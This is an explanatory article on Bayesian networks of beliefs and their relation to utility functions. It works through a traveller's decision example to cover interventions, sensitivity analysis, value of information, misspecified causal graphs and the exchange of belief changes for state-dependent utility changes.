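# Bayesian networks as models of an agent's beliefs, and their relation to its utility function

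## What is a Bayesian network of beliefs, and where does utility enter?

A Bayesian network is a directed graph without cycles over a set of variables, with a table of probabilities for each variable. The product of the tables gives the probability of every combination of values the variables can take. Decision theorists can use one to represent the beliefs of an agent, meaning any person, firm or machine that chooses between actions. They represent the agent's goals separately with a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome. Beliefs and utility together determine the expected utility of each action, which is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In decision theory, a rational agent takes the action with the highest expected utility.

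Expected utility multiplies probabilities by utilities, so doubling either factor has the same effect on the product. In *Utility vs Probability*, Stuart Armstrong (2015) asked how far a change of belief and a change of utility can substitute for each other in artificial agents, and the same question applies to any agent of this kind.

### Variables, worlds and the product formula

A random variable is a quantity or a proposition whose value the agent may not know. Suppose a traveller must decide tonight what to do tomorrow. Her plans depend on whether a storm front arrives (S), whether it rains (R) and whether the ferry company cancels the crossing (C). Each of these three variables is true or false, so there are eight combinations, or possible worlds. A joint distribution gives every world a probability, and the eight probabilities sum to 1.

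Here the probabilities are the traveller's degrees of belief, but the mathematics does not require that reading. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, expected utility theory works equally well with objective chances, or with the degrees of belief that the evidence warrants. Pearl (2014), in *Graphical Models for Probabilistic and Causal Reasoning*, describes a Bayesian network as a model of the environment, not of the reasoning process, so the traveller's network represents the weather and the ferries.

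Any joint distribution breaks up into a chain of conditional probabilities. For the traveller the chain is

P(S, R, C) = P(S) × P(R | S) × P(C | S, R),

where the bar means "given". This holds whatever she believes. The network comes from a further assumption, conditional independence: once she knows whether the front has arrived, learning about the rain would not change her belief about the ferry. The last term then shrinks to P(C | S). The graph has one arrow from S to R and one from S to C, and S is the parent of both. The general rule, as artint.info's *9.3 Belief Networks*, part of an online textbook by David Poole and Alan Mackworth, sets it out, is to put the variables in some order and to choose as the parents of each variable a minimal set of earlier ones that makes the remaining earlier ones irrelevant to it. The joint distribution is then

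P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | parents of X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | parents of Xₙ).

The traveller gives the storm front a probability of 0.3. If there is a front, the probability of rain is 0.9 and the probability of cancellation is 0.5. If there is no front, these probabilities are 0.2 and 0.1. These five numbers determine the probability of each of the eight worlds.

| Storm front | Rain | Ferry | Product of the tables | Probability |
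|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | cancelled | 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.5 | 0.135 |
| yes | yes | runs | 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.5 | 0.135 |
| yes | no | cancelled | 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.5 | 0.015 |
| yes | no | runs | 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.5 | 0.015 |
| no | yes | cancelled | 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.1 | 0.014 |
| no | yes | runs | 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.9 | 0.126 |
| no | no | cancelled | 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.1 | 0.056 |
| no | no | runs | 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 | 0.504 |

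Adding the probabilities of the four worlds with rain gives P(R) = 0.41, and adding those of the four with a cancellation gives P(C) = 0.22. Rain and cancellation are independent only once we know whether there is a front. They occur together with probability 0.149, well above the 0.09 that independence would give, because a front makes both more likely.

Without the independence assumption, the traveller would need seven numbers instead of five (the eighth follows because the probabilities sum to 1). The saving grows quickly with the number of variables. Poole and Mackworth's main example has six true-or-false variables about a fire alarm, and its tables contain 12 numbers, where an unrestricted joint distribution needs 63. Thirty such variables give about a billion worlds, but 240 numbers are enough if no variable has more than three parents. The limit on parents matters because a variable's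 table doubles in size with each true-or-false parent.

The order of the variables also affects how many numbers the network needs. If the traveller orders them as rain, ferry, front, then rain must be a parent of the ferry, and both must be parents of the front, so she is back to seven numbers for the same beliefs. Poole observes in *Logic, Knowledge Representation and Bayesian Decision Theory* that one distribution can have several networks, and that nothing in the definition of a network is causal.

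### Learning a value and setting a value

An agent can come to hold a variable at a certain value in two ways, and a network treats them differently.

An agent conditions on a variable when it learns the variable's value. It discards every world in which the variable has some other value and rescales the probabilities of the rest so that they sum to 1. In the fire-alarm example, a fire or tampering can set off the alarm, the alarm makes people leave the building, and a colleague sometimes reports that they are leaving. Fire also causes smoke. Before the agent observes anything, fire has probability 0.01 and tampering 0.02. A report that people are leaving raises these to 0.23 and 0.40. If the agent then sees smoke, fire rises to 0.96 and tampering falls to 0.03, because fire now accounts for the report. Evidence about an effect can therefore change the probabilities of its causes, against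 the direction of the arrows, and evidence for one cause can lower the probability of another.

An intervention sets the variable from outside. Pearl's example is a garden in which the season influences both the rain and the use of a sprinkler. Someone who sees the sprinkler running can infer that the season is probably dry and that it probably has not rained. Someone who turns the sprinkler on can infer neither. To represent the second case, Pearl removes the arrow from season to sprinkler, drops the sprinkler's own table from the product and fixes its value at "on":

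P(season, rain, wet, slippery | do(sprinkler on)) = P(season) × P(rain | season) × P(wet | rain, sprinkler on) × P(slippery | wet).

Every other table stays as it was. Beliefs about the pavement change, and beliefs about the season do not.

This procedure gives the right answer only if the arrows run from cause to effect, and the joint distribution alone cannot guarantee that they do. Pearl reports a theorem that he proved with Thomas Verma in 1990: two graphs can represent exactly the same distributions if and only if they link the same pairs of variables and have the same cases of two unlinked variables pointing to a third. By this test, the traveller's graph is equivalent to one in which rain points to the front and the front points to the ferry. With suitable tables, this second graph gives all eight worlds the same probabilities as above, but it gives different results for interventions.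 If some outside force made it rain, the probability of a front would stay at 0.3 in the traveller's graph but rise to about 0.66 in the other. Artint.info's *11.1 Probabilistic Causal Models* defines a causal network as one in which each variable has the same probability whether one observes its parents or sets them. The traveller's network is of this kind, since she believes that fronts cause rain and cancellations.

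### Utility and its arbitrary scale

So far we have described the traveller's beliefs but not her preferences. She can walk along the coast, take the ferry, or stay where she is. Walking has a utility of 10 for her if the day is dry and 2 if it rains. The ferry is worth 8 if it runs and 0 if the company cancels it. Staying is worth 5.5 in any weather.

The theory derives such numbers from preferences between lotteries, where a lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. Poole and Mackworth call an agent rational if its preferences satisfy six axioms. The agent can compare any two outcomes (completeness), and if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C (transitivity). It prefers a larger chance of the better outcome to a smaller one (monotonicity). It cares only about the final probabilities of outcomes, however many stages the lottery has (decomposability). If an outcome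 ranks between two others, some lottery over those two is exactly as good (continuity). Replacing an outcome in a lottery with one that is at least as good never makes the lottery worse (substitutability). These axioms imply that there is a utility function for which the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

The proof also gives a way to measure utility. The best outcome has utility 1 and the worst has utility 0. The utility of any outcome in between is the probability p at which the agent is indifferent between getting that outcome for certain and a lottery that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst with probability 1 − p. For the traveller, the best outcome is the dry walk and the worst is the cancelled ferry. Her utility of 5.5 for staying, on a scale from 0 to 10, means that she is indifferent between staying and a lottery with a 0.55 chance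 of the dry walk and a 0.45 chance of the cancelled ferry.

The choice of 0 and 10 as the ends of her scale was arbitrary. Multiplying a utility function by a positive number and adding any constant leaves the preferences it represents unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states this theorem by calling the utility function "unique up to positive affine transformation". Temperature scales are similar: Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zeros and units, but both give the warmer of two days the higher number. It therefore makes no sense to call one outcome twice as good as another, but comparisons of differences hold on every scale. For the traveller, the step from a wet walk to a dry one is as large as the step from a cancelled ferry to one that runs.

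Money is a poor substitute for utility in this role. Most people would rather have a million dollars than a coin toss for two million or nothing, though the average sum is the same, and the axioms permit that preference. Other common preferences violate the axioms. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. 72% chose the programme with a certain result when the descriptions counted lives saved, but only 22% did when they counted deaths, although the programmes were the same. artint.info treats expected utility as a standard for rational choice and leaves the description of human behaviour to other theories. Anyone whose choices change with the wording has no single utility function over the results, so the question of trading it against beliefs does not arise.

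### Expected utility and the influence diagram

For an action a, expected utility is the sum, over all worlds w, of the probability of w given a, multiplied by the utility of doing a in w:

EU(a) = Σ P(w | a) × u(a, w).

The utility of walking depends only on whether it rains, and the utility of taking the ferry depends only on whether it is cancelled, so the eight terms in each sum reduce to two.

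| Action | Calculation | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Walk | 0.59 × 10 + 0.41 × 2 | 6.72 |
| Ferry | 0.78 × 8 + 0.22 × 0 | 6.24 |
| Stay | 5.5 in every world | 5.5 |

The traveller walks, but an observer could not have predicted this from her beliefs alone. If the ferry were worth 9 to her when it runs, its expected utility would be 7.02 and she would take it, with the same beliefs about the weather.

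An influence diagram is a Bayesian network with added nodes for decisions and utility. Pearl traces it to work by Ronald Howard and James Matheson in 1981. By convention, ovals stand for random variables, rectangles for decisions and a diamond for utility. Poole (2001), in *Dimensions of Representations for Acting under Uncertainty*, explains that the meaning of an arrow depends on the node it enters. An arrow into an oval marks probabilistic dependence, an arrow into a rectangle marks information the agent will have when it decides, and an arrow into the diamond marks something the utility depends on. A decision node has no probability table, because the agent chooses its value.

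The traveller's diagram has the three ovals she started with, a rectangle for her decision, and a diamond with arrows coming from the decision, the rain and the ferry. No arrow runs from the storm front to the diamond because she minds a front only for the rain and the cancellation it may bring. If she never observes the front directly, it is also a latent variable, included in her network because it explains why rain and cancellations go together. The rectangle has no incoming arrows, since she decides tonight on what she already believes, and no arrows to the ovals, since nothing she does will change the weather or the timetable.

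Her problem has no arrow from the decision to a random variable, but other problems do. In artint.info's *12.2 One-Off Decisions*, a delivery robot chooses between a short route past some stairs and a long way round, and also whether to wear protective pads. There is an arrow from the choice of route to the accident variable because the route changes the probability of an accident, which is 0.2 on the short way and 0.01 on the long one. The pads don't affect that probability, only how bad an accident would be. Going the short way with pads has the highest expected utility, 0.2 × 35 + 0.8 × 95 = 83, compared with 80.6 for the short way without them.

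When actions can influence the variables or give evidence about them, it can matter how we interpret P(w | a). In evidential decision theory, which Richard Jeffrey defended, it is the ordinary probability of w conditional on the action. In causal decision theory, it depends instead on what the action would cause. Both theories give the traveller the same three numbers, because her choice neither affects the weather nor gives her any evidence about it.

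### Three senses of "equivalent"

The traveller's calculation used only P(R) = 0.41 and P(C) = 0.22 from her network, not the relationship between rain and cancellation. A second traveller with the same utilities and the same two probabilities, but who thought rain and cancellation were unrelated, would compute the same three expected utilities and would also walk. But the two would disagree about the value of a bet that pays only if it rains and the ferry is cancelled, since the first gives that event a probability of 0.149 and the second about 0.09.

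Two agents are equivalent in the first sense if they make the *same choices*. An agent here is a pair consisting of one set of beliefs and one utility function. Equivalence is always relative to a range of decisions, so the two travellers are equivalent for tomorrow's three options but not for bets on the weather. Poole summarises the classical theorems as showing that a rational agent acts "as though" it had probabilities and utilities. If we know only an agent's behaviour, more than one such pair may fit it. An exchange, which replaces a change of belief with a change of utility or the reverse, has to preserve every choice in the range.

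A second sense concerns *mathematical form*. The traveller's joint distribution is a product of small tables, each containing probabilities that sum to 1. Her utility function is also a table, but its entries need not sum to 1, and adding a constant to all of them or multiplying them all by a positive number doesn't change her preferences. Questions about structure include whether a large utility function breaks up into small pieces, as a joint distribution does, and whether a graph can display those pieces. Two agents could agree on every choice even if only one of them had a utility function that breaks up in this way.

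The third sense is *translation*. Even if beliefs and utilities differ in form, one procedure might rewrite a utility function as a probability table inside the network, and another might recover the original function from the result. The translation must preserve the traveller's decision for tomorrow, and if she updates her beliefs after hearing a new forecast, it must still lead her to the same action as the original beliefs and utilities would.

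## How does a change of belief change expected utility?

A change in an agent's beliefs can change the expected utilities of its actions without changing its utility function. Suppose the traveller hears a worse forecast and raises the probability of a storm front from 0.3 to 0.6. The expected utility of walking falls from 6.72 to 5.04, and that of the ferry from 6.24 to 5.28. Staying, at 5.5, becomes her best option. Her utilities for the outcomes do not change, because they are measured with lotteries whose probabilities don't depend on the forecast.

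The opposite case came up earlier, when a higher utility for the ferry changed her choice without any change in her beliefs.

With the utility function fixed, and writing P for the old beliefs and P′ for the new ones, the change for an action a is

EU′(a) − EU(a) = Σ (P′(w | a) − P(w | a)) × u(a, w).

The differences in brackets sum to zero because each set of probabilities sums to 1. Adding a constant to every utility therefore doesn't affect the change in expected utility. The change depends only on how much better or worse the worlds that gain probability are than the worlds that lose it.

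### Straight lines and thresholds

Write s for the probability of a front. Rain then has probability 0.2 + 0.7s and cancellation 0.1 + 0.4s, which gives

- Walk: 8.4 − 5.6s
- Ferry: 7.2 − 3.2s
- Stay: 5.5

Each expected utility is a straight line in s. The lines for walking and the ferry cross at s = 0.5, and the ferry's line drops below 5.5 at about s = 0.531. The traveller walks if s is below 0.5, takes the ferry if it is between 0.5 and 0.531, and stays if it is higher. Changing her belief from 0.05 to 0.45 therefore has no effect on what she does, but a much smaller change, from 0.49 to 0.54, takes her from walking to staying.

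The same is true of every other number in her tables, because the probability of a world is the product of one entry from each table, so no entry is multiplied by itself. Bhattacharjya and Shachter (2012), in *Sensitivity analysis in decision circuits*, describe the expected utility of a strategy as multilinear in the probabilities, meaning linear in any one of them while the others stay fixed. (When the probability of "true" rises, that of "false" in the same row must fall by the same amount.) If two entries change together, the combined effect can differ from the sum of the separate effects, because the product of the two entries also matters.

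The slope of the line for a given entry has a simple form:

slope = P(the parents have those values) × (EU if the variable is true − EU if it is false),

where both expected utilities assume those values of the parents. The front has no parents, and walking is worth 2.8 with a front and 8.4 without one, so its slope is −5.6. For the probability of rain given a front, the slope is 0.3 × (2 − 10) = −2.4. An entry that applies only in rare circumstances therefore has little influence on expected utility, unless a great deal is at stake in those circumstances.

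The admissible interval of an entry, as Bhattacharjya and Shachter call it, is the range of values over which the present choice stays best. To find how far the entry can rise, we divide the best action's lead in expected utility over each rival by the rate at which that lead shrinks, and take the smallest result. Walking leads the ferry by 0.48, and the lead shrinks by 2.4 per unit of s, so the two are equal after s rises by 0.2. Staying would equal walking after a rise of about 0.218. The intervals for all five of the traveller's numbers are as follows.

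| Probability | Present value | Walking is best while it is |
|---|---|---|
| Front | 0.3 | below 0.5 |
| Rain, given a front | 0.9 | anywhere from 0 to 1 |
| Rain, given no front | 0.2 | below 0.286 |
| Cancellation, given a front | 0.5 | above 0.3 |
| Cancellation, given no front | 0.1 | above 0.014 |

If her other numbers stay the same, the traveller will still walk however wrong she is about how often fronts bring rain. But an error of 0.09 in her probability of rain on days without a front is enough to change her choice. In Bhattacharjya and Shachter's example, a friend can buy a weather report before deciding whether to take an umbrella. The friend's probability of sunshine is 0.6, and her best plan is to buy the report and follow it. This plan remains best for any probability from 0.44 to 0.84. Outside that range, she is confident enough about the weather that the report is not worth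 its price.

These lines are straight only before the agent observes anything. If the traveller wakes to rain, her probability of a front changes from s to 0.9s / (0.2 + 0.7s), which is a curve. But the denominator, the probability of rain, is the same for every action, so she can multiply each expected utility by it and compare straight lines again. After seeing rain, she prefers staying if s exceeds about 0.20, compared with 0.53 without the observation.

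### Which beliefs can matter at all

Some beliefs have no bearing on a decision, whatever their probabilities, and a test called d-separation can identify many of them from the graph alone. A path between two variables is blocked if the agent knows the value of a variable along it, unless two of the path's arrows point into that variable. A path is also blocked if two of its arrows point into a variable and the agent knows neither that variable nor any of its descendants. If every path between two variables is blocked, learning one cannot change the agent's beliefs about the other.

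In the traveller's diagram, two paths lead from the front to the utility node, one through the rain and one through the ferry. If she already knew about both the rain and the ferry, both paths would be blocked, and a change in her belief about the front would not change her expected utility. If she knew only about the rain, the path through the ferry would remain open, so a change in that belief could still change her expected utility.

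*Bayes-Ball* (Shachter, 2013) turns the test into a procedure that finds the relevant tables in one sweep of the graph. An imaginary ball starts at the node of interest and travels along the arrows in either direction. A variable with an unknown value passes a ball from a parent on to all its children, and a ball from a child on to all its parents and children. A variable with a known value stops a ball from a child, and sends a ball from a parent back to all the variable's parents. A variable's table can matter only if the ball goes from the variable to its parents, or would if it had any.

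Suppose the traveller's network also contained the length of the queue at the ticket office, with the ferry as its only parent. Starting from utility, the ball reaches the queue from the ferry and can go no further. The table for the queue is therefore irrelevant, and she need not fill it in. If she could see the queue before deciding, the ball would bounce back up to the ferry, and she would need the table to interpret what she saw.

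The graph can only show that a belief might matter. In Shachter's example, a player wins a prize if two coins match. Both coins have arrows to the prize, but seeing one of them changes the chance of winning only if the coins are biased. If they are fair, the chance stays at one half. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) proved a general result for single decisions in *Agent Incentives*. If a variable that the decision does not influence would remain connected to utility, given the decision and everything else the agent observes, then some choice of tables and utilities makes it worth observing. No test based on the graph alone can therefore rule out more variables than this one. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (2022) extends the result to several decisions, where one has to repeat the test because removing one useless observation can make another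 useless.

### The value of learning something first

The traveller might be able to find out about the front before she chooses. With a front, her best option is to stay, at 5.5. Without one it is to walk, at 8.4. Before she hears the answer, her expected utility is

0.3 × 5.5 + 0.7 × 8.4 = 7.53,

compared with 6.72 if she has to choose in ignorance. The value of learning S is the difference, 0.81.

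*A Graph-Theoretic Analysis of Information Value* (Poh and Horvitz, 2013) proves briefly that this difference is never negative. An informed agent picks the best action for each value of the variable and then averages over the values. An uninformed agent averages first and has to pick one action for all the values. The informed agent could always ignore what it learns and take that same action, so it cannot expect to do worse. The information has no value if the same action is best whatever the agent learns. Learning S moves s to 0 or 1, and the gain comes from the bends in the upper edge of the three lines above. An agent with only one action has a single straight line, so it gains nothing from learning.

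The same calculation for the other variables gives these values.

| Learned before choosing | Expected utility | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.72 | 0 |
| Ferry | 7.45 | 0.73 |
| Front | 7.53 | 0.81 |
| Rain | 8.16 | 1.44 |
| Rain and ferry | 8.81 | 2.09 |

Poh and Horvitz show that part of such a ranking follows from the graph without any arithmetic. If X separates Y from utility, and the decision influences neither, then learning X is worth at least as much as learning Y. Once the traveller knows about the ferry, the queue at the ticket office adds nothing useful, so looking at the queue is worth at most 0.73, the value of learning about the ferry. Rain and ferry together separate the front from utility, so learning both is worth at least as much as learning about the front. Neither separates them alone, and in the table one is worth more than the front and the other less.

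These gains are in units of utility, so they double if she doubles her utility scale. Poh and Horvitz define the value of information as the most an agent would pay to learn the answer. This price matches the gain in expected utility only if the agent's utility is linear in money. Bhattacharjya and Shachter put the value of knowing the weather at $21.30 for the friend with the umbrella, whose utility is not linear in money.

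### Acting on the wrong graph

So far we have assumed that the traveller's network is correct. The proof that information never hurts uses the agent's own probabilities. If those are wrong, the proof shows only that the agent expects the information not to hurt.

The second traveller from the previous section, who thinks rain and cancellations are unrelated, has a wrong network of this kind. It leaves out the front and has no arrows, although her records give her the right probabilities for rain and cancellation separately. Her mistake does no harm as long as she observes nothing. Suppose both travellers wake to rain, so walking is worth only 2. The second traveller still gives cancellation a probability of 0.22, expects 6.24 from the ferry and takes it. But rain makes a front likely, which raises the true probability of cancellation to about 0.36. The ferry is therefore worth about 5.09,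 and she should have stayed, which is worth 5.5.

Ran Spiegler, an economist, built a general model of agents like her. In *Bayesian Networks and Boundedly Rational Expectations* (2014), he gives the agent a true long-run distribution p over a set of variables and a graph of its own, which may be wrong. The agent fits its graph to the data. For each variable it takes the true probabilities given the parents in its own graph, and it multiplies them:

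belief(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁ | its parents in the agent's graph) × … × p(xₙ | its parents in the agent's graph).

Every probability table is accurate, so any error comes from the agent's assumptions about which variables are independent. An agent whose network has no arrows treats all variables as independent. Unnecessary arrows do no harm, because the rows they add to a table repeat the same probabilities. *Causal Persuasion* (2026) credits Spiegler with pioneering this approach to causal misperception in economics.

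The second traveller is a mild case because nothing she does affects the weather or the ferries. In Spiegler's model, the agent's action is one of the variables, and the agent forms its beliefs from data that include its own past behaviour. In one of his examples, a government chooses between austerity and expansion. Growth is high half the time, whatever the government does. Public debt is high only when expansion coincides with low growth. The government's payoff is 1 for expansion plus k for high growth, and debt does not affect the payoff. With correct beliefs, the government would always choose expansion.

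The government, however, believes that debt determines growth, so its graph runs from policy to debt to growth. Let e be the share of the time that it has chosen expansion. In the data, high debt never goes with high growth, and low debt goes with high growth with probability 1/(2 − e). Austerity always produces low debt, and expansion does so half the time. The government therefore expects

- Austerity: k/(2 − e)
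- Expansion: 1 + k/(2(2 − e))

The government's own choices affect both lines through e. If it always expands, then e = 1 and austerity looks better whenever k is greater than 2, so it will stop expanding. If it always chooses austerity, then e = 0 and austerity looks at least as good only when k is 4 or more. When k is between 2 and 4, the only stable pattern is a mixture of the two policies. For k = 3, the government expands half the time and expects a payoff of 2 from either policy, although the true values are 2.5 for expansion and 1.5 for austerity.

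Spiegler calls such a pattern a *personal equilibrium*. Each action the agent takes is best according to the beliefs it gets by fitting its graph to the data those actions produce. He lets the agent occasionally take other actions by mistake, so that there are data on them too. He proves that at least one such pattern always exists, though it may have to be a mixture. The earlier method of fixing the beliefs and then comparing the lines no longer works for this government, because a new policy would change the table for growth given debt. Spiegler gives the exact condition under which this method is safe for an agent that receives no signal before it acts and believes that no other variable directly causes its action. Any variable that has no arrow from the action in the agent's graph must really be independent of the action, given the parents the graph assigns to that variable. The second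 traveller meets this condition when she chooses without looking outside, but the government does not.

Spiegler argues that someone with so much data can still keep a wrong graph if the data has gaps. Suppose each record contains the level of debt and either the policy or the growth rate, but not both. If someone fills each gap by drawing from the records that contain the missing item, policy and growth will be independent given debt in the completed data, which matches the government's mistaken belief.

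An agent that adds a missing arrow to its graph may choose worse than before if other arrows are still missing. Spiegler compares agents whose graphs are all incomplete, in problems where the action does not affect the other variables. For any two such graphs that are not equivalent, the first leads to the better choice under some utilities and true distributions, and the second does under others.

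An agent whose forecasts are accurate on average can also make bad decisions. In *Can Agents with Causal Misperceptions be Systematically Fooled?* (2016), Spiegler shows that an agent's forecasts are never systematically biased if and only if its graph is perfect, which means that any two parents of the same variable are linked. The second traveller's graph is perfect because it has no arrows, so no variable has parents. Her forecast of 0.22 is too low on wet days, when the true value is 0.36, and too high on dry days, when it is 0.12, and these errors cancel out on average. But she considers the ferry only on wet days, so her forecast is too low every time she decides whether to take it.

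### Revising the graph

Spiegler's agents never question their graphs. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026) makes this point about a related example of his, in which someone keeps taking a useless diet supplement without using the data on intake and disease that would refute the belief behind it. *Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) shows that even an agent willing to learn from its results may never get the causes right.

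Their agent faces the same true causal model in every period. Each variable is a fixed function of other variables and of background conditions, which vary randomly between periods with a distribution the agent knows. The agent assigns probabilities to a finite set of possible models. In each period it sets some variables by intervention, observes the others, and updates its beliefs. If it observes something that every model it believes in rules out, it adopts new beliefs over models that can explain the observation. When it picks an action, it counts both the immediate utility and the discounted value of what it expects to learn. A *steady state* consists of beliefs and an action such that the action is best given the beliefs, and its results give the agent no reason to revise them.

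The agent always reaches a steady state if the background conditions never vary, the true model is among those it could fall back on, and it breaks ties consistently. This is because every change of belief rules out at least one model, and there are only finitely many. But the steady state need not be correct. Halpern and colleagues imagine a tribe who perform a ritual before every dawn because they believe the sun would not rise otherwise. They expect a utility of 9 from performing the ritual and 0 from skipping it. Each morning the sun rises as predicted, so they learn nothing. Skipping the ritual once would refute their belief, but they are certain of what would happen, so they see no value in trying.

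A colonial governor who pays a bounty for dead cobras fares better than the tribe. He expects a utility of −1 with the bounty and −2 without it. But people start breeding cobras, many escape, and his utility is −5. His model rules this out, so he abandons it and withdraws the bounty. Both he and the tribe began with complete confidence in a false model, but his mistake led him to take the one action that would expose it. Because of theirs, the tribe never took the action that would have revealed it.

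When background conditions are random, the agent may never settle on one choice. Suppose it must choose between two levers, and is sure that one pays three-quarters of the time and the other half the time, but does not know which is which. In fact both pay half the time. If it kept pulling the right lever, it would come to believe that the left one is better, and if it kept pulling the left, it would conclude the opposite. Halpern and colleagues prove that it switches back and forth forever. Both of its hypotheses allow every individual result, so it never uses the fallback. The switching does not reduce its utility here, since the levers are equally good, but the agent always expects at least 0.625 from the lever that looks better and receives 0.5 on average. Random conditions can also lead an agent to keep repeating an experiment that reduces its utility, because it believes the experiment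 might be informative when it never is.

The traveller who left out the storm front would have the same difficulty. Her network allows for a cancelled ferry on a wet day, so no single bad morning would force her to give up the network. Halpern and colleagues also describe an agent that suspects its list of models is incomplete. It assigns each action some probability of producing a surprise, and assigns a value to surprises in general, without knowing what they would be. Such an agent might skip the ritual one morning to see what happens, but only if the options it already understands look poor enough.

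## When can a change of belief be replaced by a change of utility?

Expected utility multiplies probabilities by utilities, so the traveller can be made to choose as if rain were more likely by changing her utilities and leaving her beliefs alone. Armstrong proposed this method for artificial agents in *Utility vs Probability*. He wanted a machine to act as if an event were more or less likely than it believed, and he thought that giving it a false belief was dangerous, partly because the belief might not last. In its simplest form, the method works only if the agent cannot affect whether the event occurs.

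### Doubling the odds of rain

Let X be an event that the agent cannot affect, such as rain, and let a and b be two actions. Write D(X) for the lead of a over b in expected utility if X happens, and D(not X) for the lead if it does not. Overall, a leads b by

P(X) × D(X) + P(not X) × D(not X).

Now double the odds of X, meaning the ratio of P(X) to P(not X). The two probabilities must still sum to 1, so we divide by Ω = 2P(X) + P(not X), and the lead becomes

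(2P(X) × D(X) + P(not X) × D(not X)) / Ω.

Suppose instead that we keep the old probabilities and double every utility in the worlds where X happens. This doubles D(X) and leaves D(not X) as it was, so the lead is

2P(X) × D(X) + P(not X) × D(not X).

The two results differ only by the factor Ω, which is positive and the same for every pair of actions. The action with the higher expected utility under the new beliefs therefore also has the higher expected utility under the new utilities. Halving the utilities in the worlds without X would work equally well, since this gives the same utility function on a different scale.

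A reader of Armstrong's post suspected that the method would fail with more than two actions. Armstrong replied that it would not, because the definition of the new utility function does not refer to any particular action. We can check this with the traveller, who has three actions. Her odds of rain are 0.41 to 0.59. Doubling them gives Ω = 1.41 and raises the probability of rain to 0.58.

| Action | Expected utility with doubled odds of rain | Expected utility with doubled utilities in rain |
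|---|---|---|
| Ferry | 5.91 | 8.33 |
| Stay | 5.5 | 7.76 |
| Walk | 5.35 | 7.54 |

Each number on the right is 1.41 times the number on its left, apart from rounding. The traveller used to walk, and either change makes her take the ferry. The ferry itself has become less attractive than before, at 5.91 instead of 6.24, because rain is a sign of a front and the probability of cancellation rises from 0.22 to 0.26. (A change to the rain table alone would leave the front and the ferry as they were, so "believing that rain is more likely" can mean more than one thing.)

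Under the new utilities, staying is worth 5.5 on a dry day and 11 on a wet one, although the traveller gets the same thing in both cases. Decision theorists call utility state-dependent when the utility of an outcome varies with the state of the world in which the agent receives it. Replacing the change of belief with a change of utility requires state-dependent utility, because a utility function defined only on outcomes would have to give staying the same value on both days.

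Only the differences between the options' utilities when it rains have to double, so the ranking does not depend on where the utility scale has its zero, which is arbitrary. If the traveller gave staying a utility of 0, a dry walk would be worth 4.5, a wet walk −3.5, a ferry that runs 2.5 and a cancelled one −5.5. Doubling the utilities when it rains gives expected utilities of 0.57 for the ferry, 0 for staying and −0.22 for walking. The order of the options and the gaps between them are the same as before. Moving the zero adds the same constant to every action's utility when it rains, and since no action affects the chance of rain, this adds the same amount to each expected utility.

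### The probability ratio

Doubling is a special case of a simple identity. Let P be the beliefs the agent keeps and P′ the beliefs we want it to act on. For any action a,

Σ P′(w) × u(a, w) = Σ P(w) × (P′(w) / P(w)) × u(a, w).

The fraction in the middle is the probability ratio of the world w. If we multiply the agent's utility in each world by that world's ratio, every action has exactly the expected utility it would have had under P′, not just the same rank. When the odds of rain double, the ratio is 2/1.41 = 1.42 in wet worlds and 1/1.41 = 0.71 in dry ones. Multiplying these ratios by 1.41 gives Armstrong's factors of 2 and 1.

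Baccelli (2021) uses the identity in *Expected Utility in 3D* to examine Leonard Savage's theorem, which derives an agent's probabilities and utilities from its preferences between acts. If one pair of beliefs and utilities fits the preferences, the identity gives utilities that fit them with other beliefs. A traveller who thought all eight worlds equally likely would choose as ours does if her utilities in each world equalled our traveller's, multiplied by eight times our traveller's probability for that world. The factor would be about 4.03 for the most probable world, in which there is no front, the day is dry and the ferry runs. For a dry day with a front it would be 0.12, whether or not the ferry runs.

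*Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) states the result as a theorem. If preferences meet a few standard conditions, we can represent them with any belief that gives every state a positive probability, provided that we divide the utilities in each state by the probability of that state. A steeper utility function in a state makes up for a lower probability. *The shape of incomplete preferences* likewise observes that scale factors on utility that vary with the state affect choices exactly as beliefs do.

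The ratio is positive in every world that the new beliefs leave possible, so in each of those worlds the traveller still prefers a ferry that runs to a cancelled one. Baccelli points out that the ranking of utility differences within each state also stays the same. The exchange does change how much each world counts in her decision.

### Changing one table

In a Bayesian network the ratio is often much simpler than a list of one number per world. If only one table changes, the entries from all the others cancel, and

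P′(w) / P(w) = P′(x | parents) / P(x | parents),

where x is the value that the variable with the new table has in w. The factor depends only on that variable and its parents. In the influence diagram, these variables must now have arrows to the utility node, if they do not have them already.

Suppose the traveller raises her probability of rain without a front from 0.2 to 0.5. The ratio of new to old probability is 1 in every world with a front. Without a front, it is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 if it rains and 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 if it stays dry. Here is the calculation for walking, with the old probabilities and the new utilities.

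| Front | Rain | Old probability | Old utility | Ratio | New utility | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.27 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.54 |
| yes | no | 0.03 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 0.30 |
| no | yes | 0.14 | 2 | 2.5 | 5 | 0.70 |
| no | no | 0.56 | 10 | 0.625 | 6.25 | 3.50 |

The contributions sum to 5.04. With the new beliefs and the old utilities, the probability of rain is 0.62 and walking is worth 0.38 × 10 + 0.62 × 2, which is also 5.04. In both versions, the ferry is worth 6.24 and staying is worth 5.5, so she takes the ferry.

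This exchange adds an arrow from the front to the utility node in her diagram. Her utility for a dry walk is now 10 if there is a front and 6.25 if there is none, so her utility function has to include the front even though she may never observe it directly. A small change to one table has made her utility function more complicated, and she would find it hard to explain these numbers as a matter of taste.

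A variable without parents is easier to handle. When the forecast raised her probability of a front from 0.3 to 0.6, only the front's own table changed. The ratio of the new probability to the old is 2 with a front and 4/7 without one. Multiplying the utilities by these ratios and keeping the probability at 0.3 gives 5.04 for walking, 5.28 for the ferry and 5.5 for staying, the same values as the new forecast gave.

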